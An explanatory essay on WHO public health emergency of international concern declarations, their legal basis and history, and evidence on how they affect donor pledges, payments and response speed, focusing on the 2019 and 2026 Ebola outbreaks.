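# What International Emergency Declarations Do to Funding, Markets and Public Fear, and What an AI Emergency Declaration Might Do

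## What is an international emergency declaration, and whom does it address?

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal alert that the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can declare when an outbreak or another health threat endangers more than one country. The power comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding agreement that states adopted in 2005, after the 2003 SARS epidemic showed that there was no clear legal route to a coordinated response. A Director-General first declared a PHEIC in April 2009, for H1N1 influenza ("swine flu"), and most recently on 17 May 2026, for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. No international body has a comparable power over artificial intelligence, so any estimate of what an "AI emergency" declaration would do has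 to start from the record of health emergency declarations.

### How a declaration comes about

An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, applied each criterion to the outbreak. He called it extraordinary because the Congolese province of Ituri had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and because no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus. As evidence of international spread, he cited two confirmed cases in Kampala, the Ugandan capital. He said states had to work together to find out how large the outbreak was, to coordinate surveillance, prevention and response, and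 to expand operations enough to put control measures in place.

Only eight cases had been confirmed at the time of the decision, but the true outbreak was probably much larger, because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and clusters of unexplained deaths kept turning up. The outbreak was indeed larger, and by 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

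The Director-General makes the final decision alone. Under the amended Regulations, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), he must first consult the states where the event is happening. If they agree with him, he asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts which recommendations to issue. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises him on whether to declare an emergency. Its advice is not binding. In remarks of 20 May published by WHO (2026), Tedros called the Ebola decision the first PHEIC declared before a committee had convened. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with him.

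A declaration mainly leads to advice. The Director-General must issue "temporary recommendations", which lapse after three months unless he extends them. The recommendations in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) vary with a country's risk. The DRC and Uganda should trace contacts for 21 days and screen departing travellers, their neighbours should prepare laboratories and response teams, and other countries should mostly inform people and watch for arriving travellers with fever. A declaration also legally allows WHO to pass on information that a state reported in confidence, and requires it to work to ease access to medicines, vaccines and other products.

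Reza Khabook, a researcher in international law, stresses in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that WHO's recommendations do not bind states, so a PHEIC matters only as far as states respond to it. States may go beyond WHO's advice if they can justify the extra measures on health grounds and notify WHO within 48 hours. On 17 May WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel or trade. Within days the United States had barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan by nationality, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for ninety days.

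A declaration also does not release a budget. Three days after this one, WHO had approved a total of $3.9 million from its own contingency fund for an epidemic with almost 600 suspected cases. Any further money had to come from governments and other donors, who were free to refuse.

### The declarations so far

Directors-General have declared nine of these emergencies in seventeen years.

| Event | Declared | Ended | How the decision came |
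|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | At the committee's first meeting, despite gaps in the data |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force | Over renewed international spread |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | After spread between countries |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | After clusters in Brazil and French Polynesia |
| Ebola, eastern DRC | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | At the fourth meeting, after three refusals |
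| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | One week after a first refusal |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | The Director-General overruled the committee |
| Mpox, second declaration | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | As a newer strain, clade Ib, spread |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 17 May 2026 | In force on 18 November 2026 | Before the committee met |

The Regulations also cover chemical and radioactive hazards, but every declaration has concerned a virus. Mental Floss' *8 Times the World Health Organization Declared a Public Health Emergency* noted this before the ninth declaration.

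Committees also met over three events that were never declared emergencies: Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in 2013–2015, yellow fever in 2016, and an Ebola outbreak in the Congolese province of Equateur in 2018. In three other cases, the committee declined before an emergency was later declared. The committee on eastern DRC declined three times, and the COVID-19 committee and the first mpox committee declined once each.

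The criteria do not explain very well why some events are declared emergencies and others are not. In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks and found that committees interpreted the criteria vaguely and often failed to explain which ones an event had met. A later review of 101 statements, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, found the same problems, including inconsistent treatment of human-to-human transmission. The lack of established human-to-human transmission counted against declaring MERS an emergency, but H1N1 was declared one while WHO's separate influenza scale still stood at a phase that implied no sustained human-to-human spread. The COVID-19 committee initially held back even though it knew that people were infecting each other.

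Eastern DRC is the oddest case. The committee had called that outbreak an "extraordinary event" with a risk of international spread, but declined to support declaring a PHEIC because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. A month after its third refusal, it supported a declaration, after a first case appeared in Goma, a city of two million and a transport hub. Members also felt that the world was paying too little attention, and that a PHEIC would make it "take notice and redouble our efforts". Attention was apparently a large part of what the committee wanted, although it is not among the legal criteria.

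### The pandemic emergency, and the word "pandemic"

Since 19 September 2025 a higher level has existed above the PHEIC. On that day the 2024 amendments entered into force for 182 of the 196 states that are party to the Regulations, as WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* records. A "pandemic emergency" is a PHEIC over a communicable disease that meets four further conditions, all of them at once:

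- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General decides on this level after deciding on the PHEIC. The operative articles of the amended Regulations mostly provide for the same kind of recommendations and the same duties over medicines and vaccines at both levels, so the higher one looks more like a stronger warning than a new power. The polio committee of October 2025 concluded unanimously that polio did not qualify, and in May 2026 Tedros ruled the same way on Ebola. Before 2025 a PHEIC was the most serious thing WHO could formally announce, but now,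 at least for those who know the rules, a plain PHEIC also means that WHO has explicitly found the event to fall short of something worse.

This level did not exist during COVID-19. WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on 30 January 2020. On 11 March, Tedros said that WHO now regarded it as a pandemic, and many people remember this as the day WHO declared the emergency. The word may have influenced behaviour, but it had no legal effect because "pandemic" was not then a legal category in the Regulations.

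### Who is listening

Formally, a declaration addresses states, but a much larger audience also hears it, and each group in that audience can already look up the case counts. The *signal* is what an audience infers from the act of declaring, beyond the facts already public, and it is what matters for the evidence.

Donors can infer from a declaration that WHO does not expect the affected countries to cope alone. They also know that every other donor has heard the same thing, which matters to a ministry that is willing to pay its share but not everyone else's.

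The declaration gives other governments a risk grade, a list of tasks and legal cover. Khabook, in Völkerrechtsblog, cites research on COVID-19 which found that governments routinely invoked the PHEIC in executive decrees and that courts considered it when they judged restrictions. The declaration may also have the less welcome effect of encouraging border closures, because a government that expects its neighbours to close their borders may prefer not to be the last one open.

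Investors probably care less about the virus in Ituri than about what governments will do next, such as grounding flights or buying vaccines. A declaration is some evidence of what governments will do, even if it contains no new facts about the disease.

The temporary recommendations of May 2026 discourage travel to areas where the virus has appeared, but also advise against suspending flights or refusing entry. Travellers who don't read the recommendations may find this contradictory, and the general public mostly sees only a headline. Asadu (2026), in *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*, reported for the Associated Press that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency and that WHO advised against closing borders, but neither point fits in a title. WHO had assessed the risk as low for most of the world. The COVID-19 committee complained early on about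 the "restrictive and binary nature" of the instrument, which is a problem because the same term has to serve both a nurse in Bunia, where the epidemic is, and a commuter in Oslo.

### Information, focal point or cheap statement

There are three rather different stories about how a declaration could change what these people do.

A declaration could carry **new information**. This is plausible because governments report outbreaks to WHO in confidence, and WHO generally keeps those reports from other states until it declares an emergency. Outsiders then learn some of the data and how worried the people who have it are. New information can calm as well as frighten, as when Tedros specified that Ebola was not a pandemic emergency.

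An emergency declaration could be a **focal point**, a date or place on which people converge because each expects the others to. Organisations that have to act together need a common start date, and a declaration could provide one even if nobody learned anything new about the virus from it. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) promotes a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat. Its *Day Zero* (2026) started the 100-day count on 17 May, the day of the Ebola declaration.

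A declaration could also be an **empty statement**, one that commits nobody to anything and doesn't change how people would have responded to the outbreak anyway. This is worth taking seriously as a starting assumption, because the recommendations are not binding and come with no budget. Whether a PHEIC triggers domestic action or the release of emergency funds is still a research question, which a project at the London School of Economics set out to answer.

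These explanations make different predictions. If declarations inform people, they should revise their estimates of the risk, especially those who knew least. If declarations serve as a focal point, many organisations should act at the same moment without changing their estimates. If declarations are just talk, an outbreak with one should look like an equally bad outbreak without one. Different explanations may hold for different audiences, such as donors and tourists. But the committees' inconsistency counts somewhat against the information explanation. When a committee can find an outbreak extraordinary, refuse to declare an emergency, and then declare one partly to get attention, observers learn less about the disease from its decision than the legal criteria would suggest.

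### Separating the declaration from the disease

WHO declares emergencies when outbreaks get worse, and worsening outbreaks attract money and cause fear even without a declaration. In all the evidence, this makes it hard to separate the effects of a declaration from those of the outbreak itself.

Suppose donors respond only to case numbers, giving $20,000 for each new case. An outbreak doubles weekly, with 100, 200, 400 and 800 new cases over four weeks, and because of this growth WHO declares an emergency at the start of the third week. Donors give $6 million in the two weeks before the declaration ($2 million, then $4 million) and $24 million in the two weeks after it ($8 million, then $16 million). A before-and-after comparison shows that giving quadrupled after the declaration, even though the declaration had no effect on giving in this example.

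If the declaration instead brings in an extra $3 million, donors give $27 million after it, up from $6 million before. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole $21 million rise to the declaration, which is seven times its true effect. Measuring the true effect requires a second outbreak that grew in the same way but that WHO did not declare an emergency. Giving for that outbreak rises from $6 million to $24 million, and the difference between the two rises is the $3 million that the declaration brought in.

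If investors expect a declaration, its measured effect will instead be too small. If an airline's shares would be worth 5% less with a WHO declaration than without one, and investors think a declaration is 90% likely, they will already have marked the shares down by 4.5%. The price then falls by only another 0.5% on the day of the declaration, so a researcher who looks at that day alone finds a tenth of the real effect. This is an obvious concern for COVID-19, because the committee had declined to recommend a declaration only a week earlier and the case count abroad had been rising since.

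The May 2026 declaration also closely followed other news about the outbreak. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* dates the declaration of the outbreak itself to 15 May. The two Kampala cases came to light on 15 and 16 May, and the PHEIC followed early on Sunday 17 May. When a stock exchange opened on Monday, its investors had to react to all of this news at once.

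Researchers have a few ways around this, all imperfect. They can compare declared emergencies with events that committees considered and turned down. But only MERS, yellow fever and the Equateur outbreak were never declared, and whatever persuaded the committees to refuse may also have kept donors and travellers calm. Comparing a refusal with a later declaration in the same outbreak works better. In eastern DRC, the June 2019 refusal and the July 2019 declaration concerned the same virus in the same provinces, though by July it had reached Goma.

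Measuring over short time windows also helps separate the effect of a declaration from that of the epidemic. Case numbers change much less in an afternoon than in three months, so a jump within hours of an announcement is hard to attribute to the epidemic. This method works for share prices and internet searches, but it is nearly useless for aid, which donors take weeks to promise and longer to pay. It also cannot separate the effect of the declaration from that of other news on the same day.

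The most useful cases are the declarations that people did not expect. In July 2022 Tedros declared the mpox emergency without his committee's endorsement, so even someone who had correctly guessed the experts' advice would have been surprised. In May 2026 no committee met before the declaration, so people had no meeting to anticipate. Two surprises in seventeen years are a weak basis for statistics, and the full set of nine declarations is not much better, particularly because it includes COVID-19, which can dominate any average.

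## Do donors pledge more after a declaration?

In the best-documented cases, donors promised more money after a declaration than before it, but no study appears to have isolated how much of the increase the declaration caused. The sums are also unreliable, because donors' announcements often combine pledges, commitments and disbursements, and also count staff, supplies and money moved from older projects. In *A systematic examination of international funding flows*, Quirk, Gheorghe and Hauck (2021) define a pledge as only an announced intention, a commitment as a firm written obligation backed by funds, and a disbursement as an actual transfer.

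### West Africa and Zika

WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency on 8 August 2014. The United States then took about six weeks to commit $750 million and plan the deployment of 3,000 military personnel. In that time the epidemic grew about sixfold, from roughly 1,100 cases to more than 6,500, according to *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*. This growth is a simpler explanation for the commitment than the declaration is. But the declaration may still have started the process, because a government may well need six weeks to find $750 million.

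Quirk and colleagues found two estimates of what donors pledged over the whole epidemic that were between $2.6 billion and $3.8 billion, and a United Nations report that put the figure above $9 billion. These estimates differ too much to show whether the declaration changed pledges by a few hundred million dollars.

Zika was also declared a PHEIC, on 1 February 2016, but drew far less money than Ebola. The databases that Quirk and colleagues compared record $150–180 million disbursed for Zika between 2014 and 2019, against $2.5–3.2 billion for Ebola. Many entries give only a year or a range of years, so they can't show what donors promised in the weeks before and after the Zika declaration. But donors spent about seventeen times as much on Ebola as on Zika, so the PHEIC label probably doesn't determine the amount.

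### Eastern DRC, 2019

This outbreak offers the closest thing to a fair comparison, because the declaration of 17 July 2019 followed three refusals to declare an emergency. Donors gave money before the declaration, including $100 million paid out by the World Bank. Of that, $20 million came from its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a fund for outbreak response (World Bank, *Fact Sheet*, 2019). A week after the declaration, the World Bank (2019) announced up to $300 million more. *Ebola funding increases as crisis worsens* (Chadwick and Ravelo, 2019) reported new money from the European Union and USAID, the US aid agency, around the same time.

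| Donor | Before the declaration | In the eight days after it |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, with its pandemic facility | $100 million since August 2018 | Up to $300 million |
| USAID | About $98 million | $38 million |
| European Union | €40 million for 2019 | €30 million |

Donors promised about $370 million in eight days, a sharp rise after eleven months of slower giving. The table somewhat overstates this rise, because the World Bank's first $100 million was money paid and its later $300 million was a promise. A bigger problem is that so much else happened in the same fortnight that the declaration may not explain the rise.

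On 15 July, two days before the declaration, WHO hosted a high-level event in Geneva to raise money and attention for the Ebola response. Ebola had just reached Goma, and attackers had killed two Ebola workers. The United Kingdom announced an extra $63 million at the event. Devex's *UK steps up funding for Ebola response* reports smaller pledges there, including $5 million from the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation and €300,000 from Italy. So a meeting and a worsening outbreak could bring in new pledges without a PHEIC.

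The responders were also about to publish a new and much more expensive plan. The World Bank described its $300 million as about half of what that plan would need, which suggests that the Bank based the size of the package on the plan. The declaration may still have determined which week the Bank announced it.

WHO's leaders appeared to disagree about the effect. Ten days after the declaration, Tedros told Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by TRT World, that donors had shown "renewed commitment", especially "in the last couple of weeks". That period also included the Geneva event and the case in Goma, which may also have influenced donors. In October Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said it would be a "massive overestimate" to claim that the PHEIC had "magically generated millions of dollars". Ravelo and Jerving (2019), in *WHO: Ebola in DRC still a global public health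 emergency*, reported that neighbouring countries had received $4.5 million of the $66 million they needed to prepare. But Ryan was talking about money received. He said in the same briefing that donors had pledged a lot and that the trouble was getting them to pay, so his remark is evidence against a large effect on payments but much weaker evidence against an effect on pledges.

### COVID-19 and mpox

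Neither disease gives a usable before-and-after comparison. COVID-19 hit rich countries hard early on, and their governments mostly paid for their own response. When they later pledged money to poorer countries, they were thinking of their own hospitals and economies, and the WHO announcement of 30 January 2020 can hardly have been their main reason.

Spending on preparedness, meaning laboratories, surveillance and trained staff, provides some indirect evidence. *Follow the money* counted more than $165 billion of international finance for this purpose between January 2016 and December 2022, a period that covers the Zika, eastern DRC, COVID-19 and first mpox declarations. The flow was fairly steady, except that immunisation's share rose from 15% in 2021 to 40% in 2022, when donors were paying for COVID-19 vaccination and the PHEIC was already two years old. Declarations do not seem to have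 made donors more generous towards health security in general, but these figures are weak evidence about emergency appeals, where one would expect most of the effect.

Africa CDC (the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency) declared mpox a continental emergency on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO declared its own emergency. Even a complete record of pledges by date could not separate the effects of the two declarations. Together, they still did not secure enough money. *From PHEIC to PHECs* puts the funding gap during the African response at approximately $220 million and attributes it to declining foreign aid. Donors who are cutting their budgets may have less to give, even when WHO declares an emergency.

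### Ebola in 2026

The 2026 epidemic has the fullest record of pledges, but WHO declared the emergency only two days after the DRC declared the outbreak. That leaves almost no time before the declaration in which to compare pledges.

Donors had promised almost $208 million by 23 May and about $500 million by 25 May, according to The Straits Times' *Ebola crisis in Congo draws $640 million in global pledges* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Channels TV's *Africa Secures $498.8m Ebola Response Pledges* (2026) gives the exact total and that day's case counts. The increase coincided with an online meeting of ministers and donors on 25 May. The World Bank promised $160 million for the DRC, the United States $82 million and European partners about $57 million. Cases can't have grown fast enough in two days to explain the increase, and WHO had announced no new level of alert.

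On 5 June Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, lowered that total to $315.8 million because some donors had "corrected" their figures, according to The Straits Times' *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola* (2026). In mid-June, a meeting of African heads of state and their partners raised the total to $910 million, including $80 million from African countries, according to Zawya's *African Union High-Level Meeting mobilizes USD 910 million in pledges*. On 23 September the United States convened foreign ministers from the G20 and other countries in New York, who promised another $700 million and brought the total above $2.9 billion, according to Cullinan's *Almost $3 Billion Raised For DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

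| Date | Pledged | Confirmed cases | Pledged per confirmed case | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | $499 million | 112 | $4.5 million | Ministers' meeting, online |
| 5 June | $316 million | 381 (DRC only) | $0.8 million | Donors correct their figures |
| Mid-June | $910 million | 1,138 (on 25 June) | $0.8 million | African Union leaders' meeting |
| 24 September | $2.9 billion | 7,820 | $0.4 million | Foreign ministers' meeting in New York |

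The $208 million pledged in the first week followed the declaration most closely. Even if the PHEIC had prompted all of it, it would make up only about 7% of the September total. Donors pledged the rest later, after meetings and after thousands more people had fallen ill.

The growth of the epidemic is more than enough to explain the later pledges. At June's rate of about $800,000 per confirmed case, donors would have promised over $6 billion by late September, but they promised less than half of that. The early figure of $4.5 million per case seems more likely to reflect the declaration, because few cases had been confirmed. But the DRC had also reported 906 suspected cases by then, which could have been reason enough for donors to promise large sums without a declaration.

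This arithmetic may give the declaration too little credit, because the ministers may have met on 25 May in response to WHO's declaration of an emergency eight days earlier. Some of the money from that meeting would then be due to the declaration. That explanation is plausible for May but less so for September, when the declaration was four months old and the outbreak was growing five times as fast as the previous largest Ebola epidemic.

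The pledge totals also depend on what Africa CDC counts. The $2.9 billion includes both cash and in-kind help, according to Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026). The European Union's €500 million share covers research and longer-term health security in the region as well as the immediate response. Xinhua's *Africa CDC calls for urgent Ebola funding as cases spread* (2026) reported that donors had paid out about 35% of their pledges by late October.

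### How could a declaration release money?

A declaration would raise money most directly through a **formal trigger**, meaning a rule that obliges a fund to pay once WHO declares a PHEIC, with no further decision. None of the main payments in these outbreaks clearly worked that way.

The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility did not need a PHEIC to pay. In May 2018 it made its first grant, $12 million for an Ebola outbreak in the DRC (KFF, *World Bank, U.S. Commit Additional Funds To DRC Ebola Response*). WHO never declared that outbreak a PHEIC. The facility also paid its $20 million for eastern DRC before WHO declared a PHEIC there in July 2019.

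The United Nations released up to $60 million from its Central Emergency Response Fund, which covers crises of all kinds, on 22 May 2026, five days after the Ebola declaration. Guldogan (2026) reports in *UN allocates $60 million as Ebola outbreak spreads in Central Africa* that the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, gave reasons that would have applied without a PHEIC. He wanted to get ahead of the outbreak, there was no licensed vaccine, and fighting and displacement threatened to stop responders from containing it.

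The Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, offers the closest example of a declaration triggering funding. In late May 2026, its board activated emergency procedures and made up to $220.6 million available. The fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) says that the decision "follows" the declarations by WHO and Africa CDC. The declarations did not release the money by themselves, because the board had to approve the step and countries had to apply. Most of the money was not new, since $175.7 million came from projects that the fund was already supporting.

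*From PHEIC to PHECs* proposes a funding mechanism for Africa that could release money as soon as Africa CDC declares a continental emergency and the African Union's champion for pandemic preparedness endorses the declaration. The current African Epidemics Fund relies on voluntary contributions, which may be late or inconsistent. Staff may be easier to release than money. In 2019 the head of Africa CDC said the PHEIC would enable the agency to deploy its volunteer health corps, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak in DRC declared a public health emergency of international concern*.

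**Media attention** is a second way a declaration could raise pledges. Health Policy Watch described a "flurry of media attention" and new offers of support straight after the 2019 declaration. That fits a wider pattern. *Building systems for preparedness*, a review of research on public health agencies, found several studies in which donors gave more during emergencies and less once the acute phase had passed. Tedros complained in October 2019 that "the world responds when there is panic". But Ebola in Goma and the murder of health workers would have made the news anyway, and nobody has worked out how much extra coverage the declaration brought.

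A declaration may also give finance ministries **political cover**. An official who wants to spend money abroad has to explain why this outbreak and why now, and can cite a PHEIC for both. The European Union took its €30 million in 2019 from a reserve for quick responses to unforeseen events. The outbreak was nearly a year old by then and so not quite unforeseen, but a formal emergency probably made the case easier to argue.

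A summit can give ministers the same cover for pledging without a WHO declaration. Britain made its Geneva pledge at a meeting before any PHEIC, and the largest announcements in 2026 also came at meetings. A summit gives ministers a date and an audience, and lets them see other donors paying. The declaration may therefore mainly bring donors together earlier.

### Should WHO declare an emergency to raise money?

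Aid organisations spent months in 2018 and 2019 asking WHO to declare an emergency in eastern DRC, partly because they expected a declaration to bring in funds. When Tedros declared one, he said that a PHEIC exists to prevent the international spread of disease, not to raise funds, according to *WHO declares global public health emergency in DRC Ebola outbreak* (Ravelo, 2019). He said he knew of no donor that had withheld money because there was no declaration, but added that "if that was the excuse, it can no longer be used".

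One argument against declaring an emergency to raise money is that the affected region bears the cost if other states respond by closing their borders. The committee's chair, Robert Steffen, warned that closures would have a "terrible impact" on the region's economy. The region gets nothing in return unless donors give money. In the longer term, if WHO declares emergencies when its appeals fall short, declarations will give donors more information about WHO's finances than about the disease, and donors may take the next one less seriously.

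Critics of the delay replied that WHO could have declared an emergency without bending any rules. Alexandra Phelan, a global health security expert at Georgetown University, said the outbreak had met the legal conditions for many months. An editorial in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, had already called the June 2019 refusal more political than technical and accused the committee of choosing "local protectiveness over global galvanizing", according to KFF's *Designating Ebola In DRC As Public Health Emergency Of International Concern*. WHO also needed another $324 million on top of the $114 million already committed, according to the Center for Global Development's *Committing and Allocating Ebola Financing*, which called the declaration "arguably a strategy" to raise funds.

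Tedros's point about donors is weaker than it sounds, because a donor can give too little without deliberately withholding money. Rory Stewart, then Britain's development secretary, said in Geneva that some donors wrongly believed the response was fully funded. Those donors had no reason to mention the lack of a PHEIC, but a declaration might have corrected their mistake.

I think the objection is right when an event doesn't qualify as an emergency, but mostly wrong when it does. The need for a coordinated international response is one of the legal criteria, and a response that has run out of money is a fairly good sign of that need. That leaves the practical question of whether the extra pledges are worth the risk of closed borders. We can't answer it from the 2019 record, because Goma, Geneva and the new response plan might have brought in much of the money without a declaration.

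The Center for Global Development suggested that funders avoid the choice by not waiting for a PHEIC at all. The $12 million grant of May 2018 shows that a fund can do this, but eastern DRC needed much more a year later.

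## How much of the pledged money arrives, and does help come faster?

At the end of 2014, nearly five months after WHO declared the West African Ebola emergency, donors had paid 38% of what they had pledged. In October 2026, five months after the latest Ebola declaration, they had paid 35%. The main drug trial of 2026 started faster than any earlier Ebola treatment trial, but mostly because researchers had prepared it two years earlier.

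### From a pledge to a nurse's pay

Suppose a minister pledges $10 million at a summit. The pledge becomes a commitment when the donor signs a contract with a recipient. The donor then transfers the money, usually to a UN agency. The agency may pass it on to a charity, which pays nurses and buys fuel. Any of these steps can take weeks.

The UN's Financial Tracking Service, a public database to which donors report their humanitarian aid, tracks a payment only to its first recipient, according to Karen Grépin's *International donations to the Ebola virus outbreak* (2015). It can show that a UN agency received $10 million, but not whether any of that money reached nurses. It also counts a signed contract as "funded", even if no money has moved yet.

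Adding up announcements can count the same money twice. If a government gives $10 million to an international fund, and the fund then announces $10 million for Ebola, the two announcements add up to $20 million. Overlapping dates can also lead to double counting. Quirk and colleagues found one donor reported as paying $163 million between January and October 2014, and $249 million between September 2014 and January 2015. Because these figures might describe separate payments or mostly the same money, the researchers could only record a range of $249–412 million. Across all their sources, estimates of what donors paid for Ebola between 2014 and 2019 ranged from $2.5 billion to $13.1 billion.

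When a donor moves $10 million from a malaria project to Ebola, the repurposed money pays for the Ebola response but doesn't increase total aid.

### West Africa in 2014

Grépin, then a health policy researcher at New York University, used the tracking service's data from August through December 2014. By the end of December, donors had pledged $2.89 billion and paid $1.09 billion. The affected countries received the first $500 million no earlier than mid-October, ten weeks after the declaration, and the first $1 billion no earlier than December. Even these dates are optimistic, because the database often recorded when a donor committed money rather than when the money moved.

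The amount requested from donors kept rising. WHO asked for $4.8 million in April, and on 1 August WHO and the three countries' presidents asked for $71 million. By mid-September the UN estimated the need at nearly $1 billion, and by mid-November the official request was $1.5 billion. Pledges exceeded the requests from late September, but Grépin estimated that payments still covered only about two thirds of the need at the end of the year. She concluded that donors had been generous enough but too slow, and blamed contracting procedures for part of the delay.

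Her two fractions are easy to mix up. *NEWS* (2015), a news digest in a health journal, reported that a third of the pledged money had not reached the three countries, but the actual share was nearly two thirds.

The 38% figure is uncertain, though. The database left out loans and the countries' own spending, and it undervalued help in kind, such as the medical teams from Cuba and China. Quirk and colleagues also cite a UN report whose total for money paid was almost six times Grépin's, although it covered fewer months. The same report counted $9 billion in pledges, so by its figures donors had paid roughly two thirds of what they pledged. Nobody seems to have reconciled the two counts.

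### The payments of 2026

The pledge total from the ministers' meeting on 25 May fell from almost $500 million to around $290 million within three days, according to The Citizen's *Funding pledges for Ebola outbreak almost halved, Africa CDC says* (2026). Kaseya complained that donors were calling the next day "to say no, it was a mistake". Africa CDC had published the total before checking it. Zawya's *African Leaders Mobilise Funding and Regional Response as Ebola Outbreak Escalates* (2026) reported that the agency had not yet worked out how much was new, how much was repurposed and how much was help in kind.

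The later payment figures also come from Africa CDC. Where the agency gave only a percentage or the unpaid remainder, the sum paid in this table is calculated from that figure.

| Date | Pledged | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | $910 million | Under $90 million | Under 10% |
| 22 October | About $3 billion | About $1.05 billion | 35% |
| 2 November | About $2.9 billion | About $1 billion | One third |
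| 15 November | About $2.9 billion | About $1.3 billion | About 45% |

The June figure makes donors look worse than they were, because some of the pledges were only two days old, as an Africa CDC official pointed out in Reuters' *Ebola response received less than 10% of pledges, Africa CDC says* (2026). Payments were up to 28% of the $316 million pledged as of early June, which is still low for an epidemic that was doubling within weeks. WHO's $115 million appeal was about 40% funded in mid-July. In late August the presidents of the DRC, the Central African Republic, Burundi and Uganda asked donors to pay faster and be more open about how the money was used, according to allAfrica's *Épidémie d'Ebola* (2026).

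After the New York meeting in September, Kaseya put the total at $2.997 billion and said that $700–800 million of it, about a quarter, was "new money", according to The Standard's *Ebola watch*. He probably meant money pledged that week, since the meeting brought in about $700 million, but he may have meant that the rest was repurposed. If he meant money pledged that week, no public figure shows how much of the $3 billion would have gone to Africa anyway.

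The most recent payment figure is from Khaleej Times' *Africa CDC says Ebola outbreak still out of control* (2026), in which Kaseya called on donors to release around $1.6 billion in unpaid pledges. By coincidence, Africa CDC and WHO also need nearly $1.6 billion for their next plan, which runs from November 2026 to May 2027, according to TASS's *African Union, WHO estimate cost of Ebola response in Africa* (2026). The unpaid pledges would not necessarily cover that plan, because donors have tied some of them to research or longer-term projects.

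But slow payment can't be the whole problem. WHO (2026) and Africa CDC had asked for $518 million for June to November, and by 22 October donors had paid about twice that. Yet the money had not reached many of the people doing the work. allAfrica's *Une réunion du G20 débloque 2,6 milliards de dollars d'engagements* cites a field report of 21 September that found community workers unpaid for more than four months and no free beds in Butembo or Katwa, in North Kivu province. In November the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) described ambulances without fuel and untrained staff in the hotspots, and Kaseya admitted that some health workers had not been paid for months.

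One explanation is that the total includes help in kind, such as a donated laboratory, which can't be used to pay a burial team. Another is duplication, which Kaseya himself cited along with poor coordination between donors and the Congolese government. Small needs can also go unmet while donors announce large sums. In mid-September Africa CDC still lacked $14.6 million for three vaccine studies, about half a percent of what donors had pledged by the end of that month.

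The Congolese government and Africa CDC now want to trace the money to its final use, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Supports DR Congo in Strengthening Transparency and Accountability* (2026). In 2015, Sierra Leone's auditor found that ministries had lost $3 million of the country's own Ebola funds and could not fully account for another $2.5 million. Tracing might reassure donors who hold back for fear of fraud, but the extra paperwork could slow payments in the short run.

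### Staff, laboratories and the 100 Days Mission

Some help arrived faster than the money. In the first 100 days, the Ebola response went from one testing site to 19 laboratories, which could handle more than 3,000 samples a day, and opened over 1,300 beds (Cullinan, 2026, *Ebola at 100 Days*).

The 100 Days Mission set a public deadline for research. Within 100 days of a declared pandemic threat, there should be accurate rapid tests, a first treatment, and vaccines ready for large-scale use. IPPS started the count on the day of the declaration. The dates in this table come from IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) and its final update, *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). An emergency listing is WHO's fast-track approval for products needed urgently in a crisis.

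| Milestone | Tests | Treatments | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 (17 May) | No approved bedside test | None approved | None approved |
| Days 15, 30 and 45 | No emergency listing yet | No trial patient yet | No human trial yet |
| Day 60 (16 July) | One listed, on 2 July | Two trials with participants | Oxford's trial open, nobody vaccinated |
| Day 75 (31 July) | Still one listed | Both trials recruiting | First person vaccinated, on 24 July |
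| Day 100 (25 August) | Three listed | 200 patients in the main trial | Second candidate in humans, none approved |

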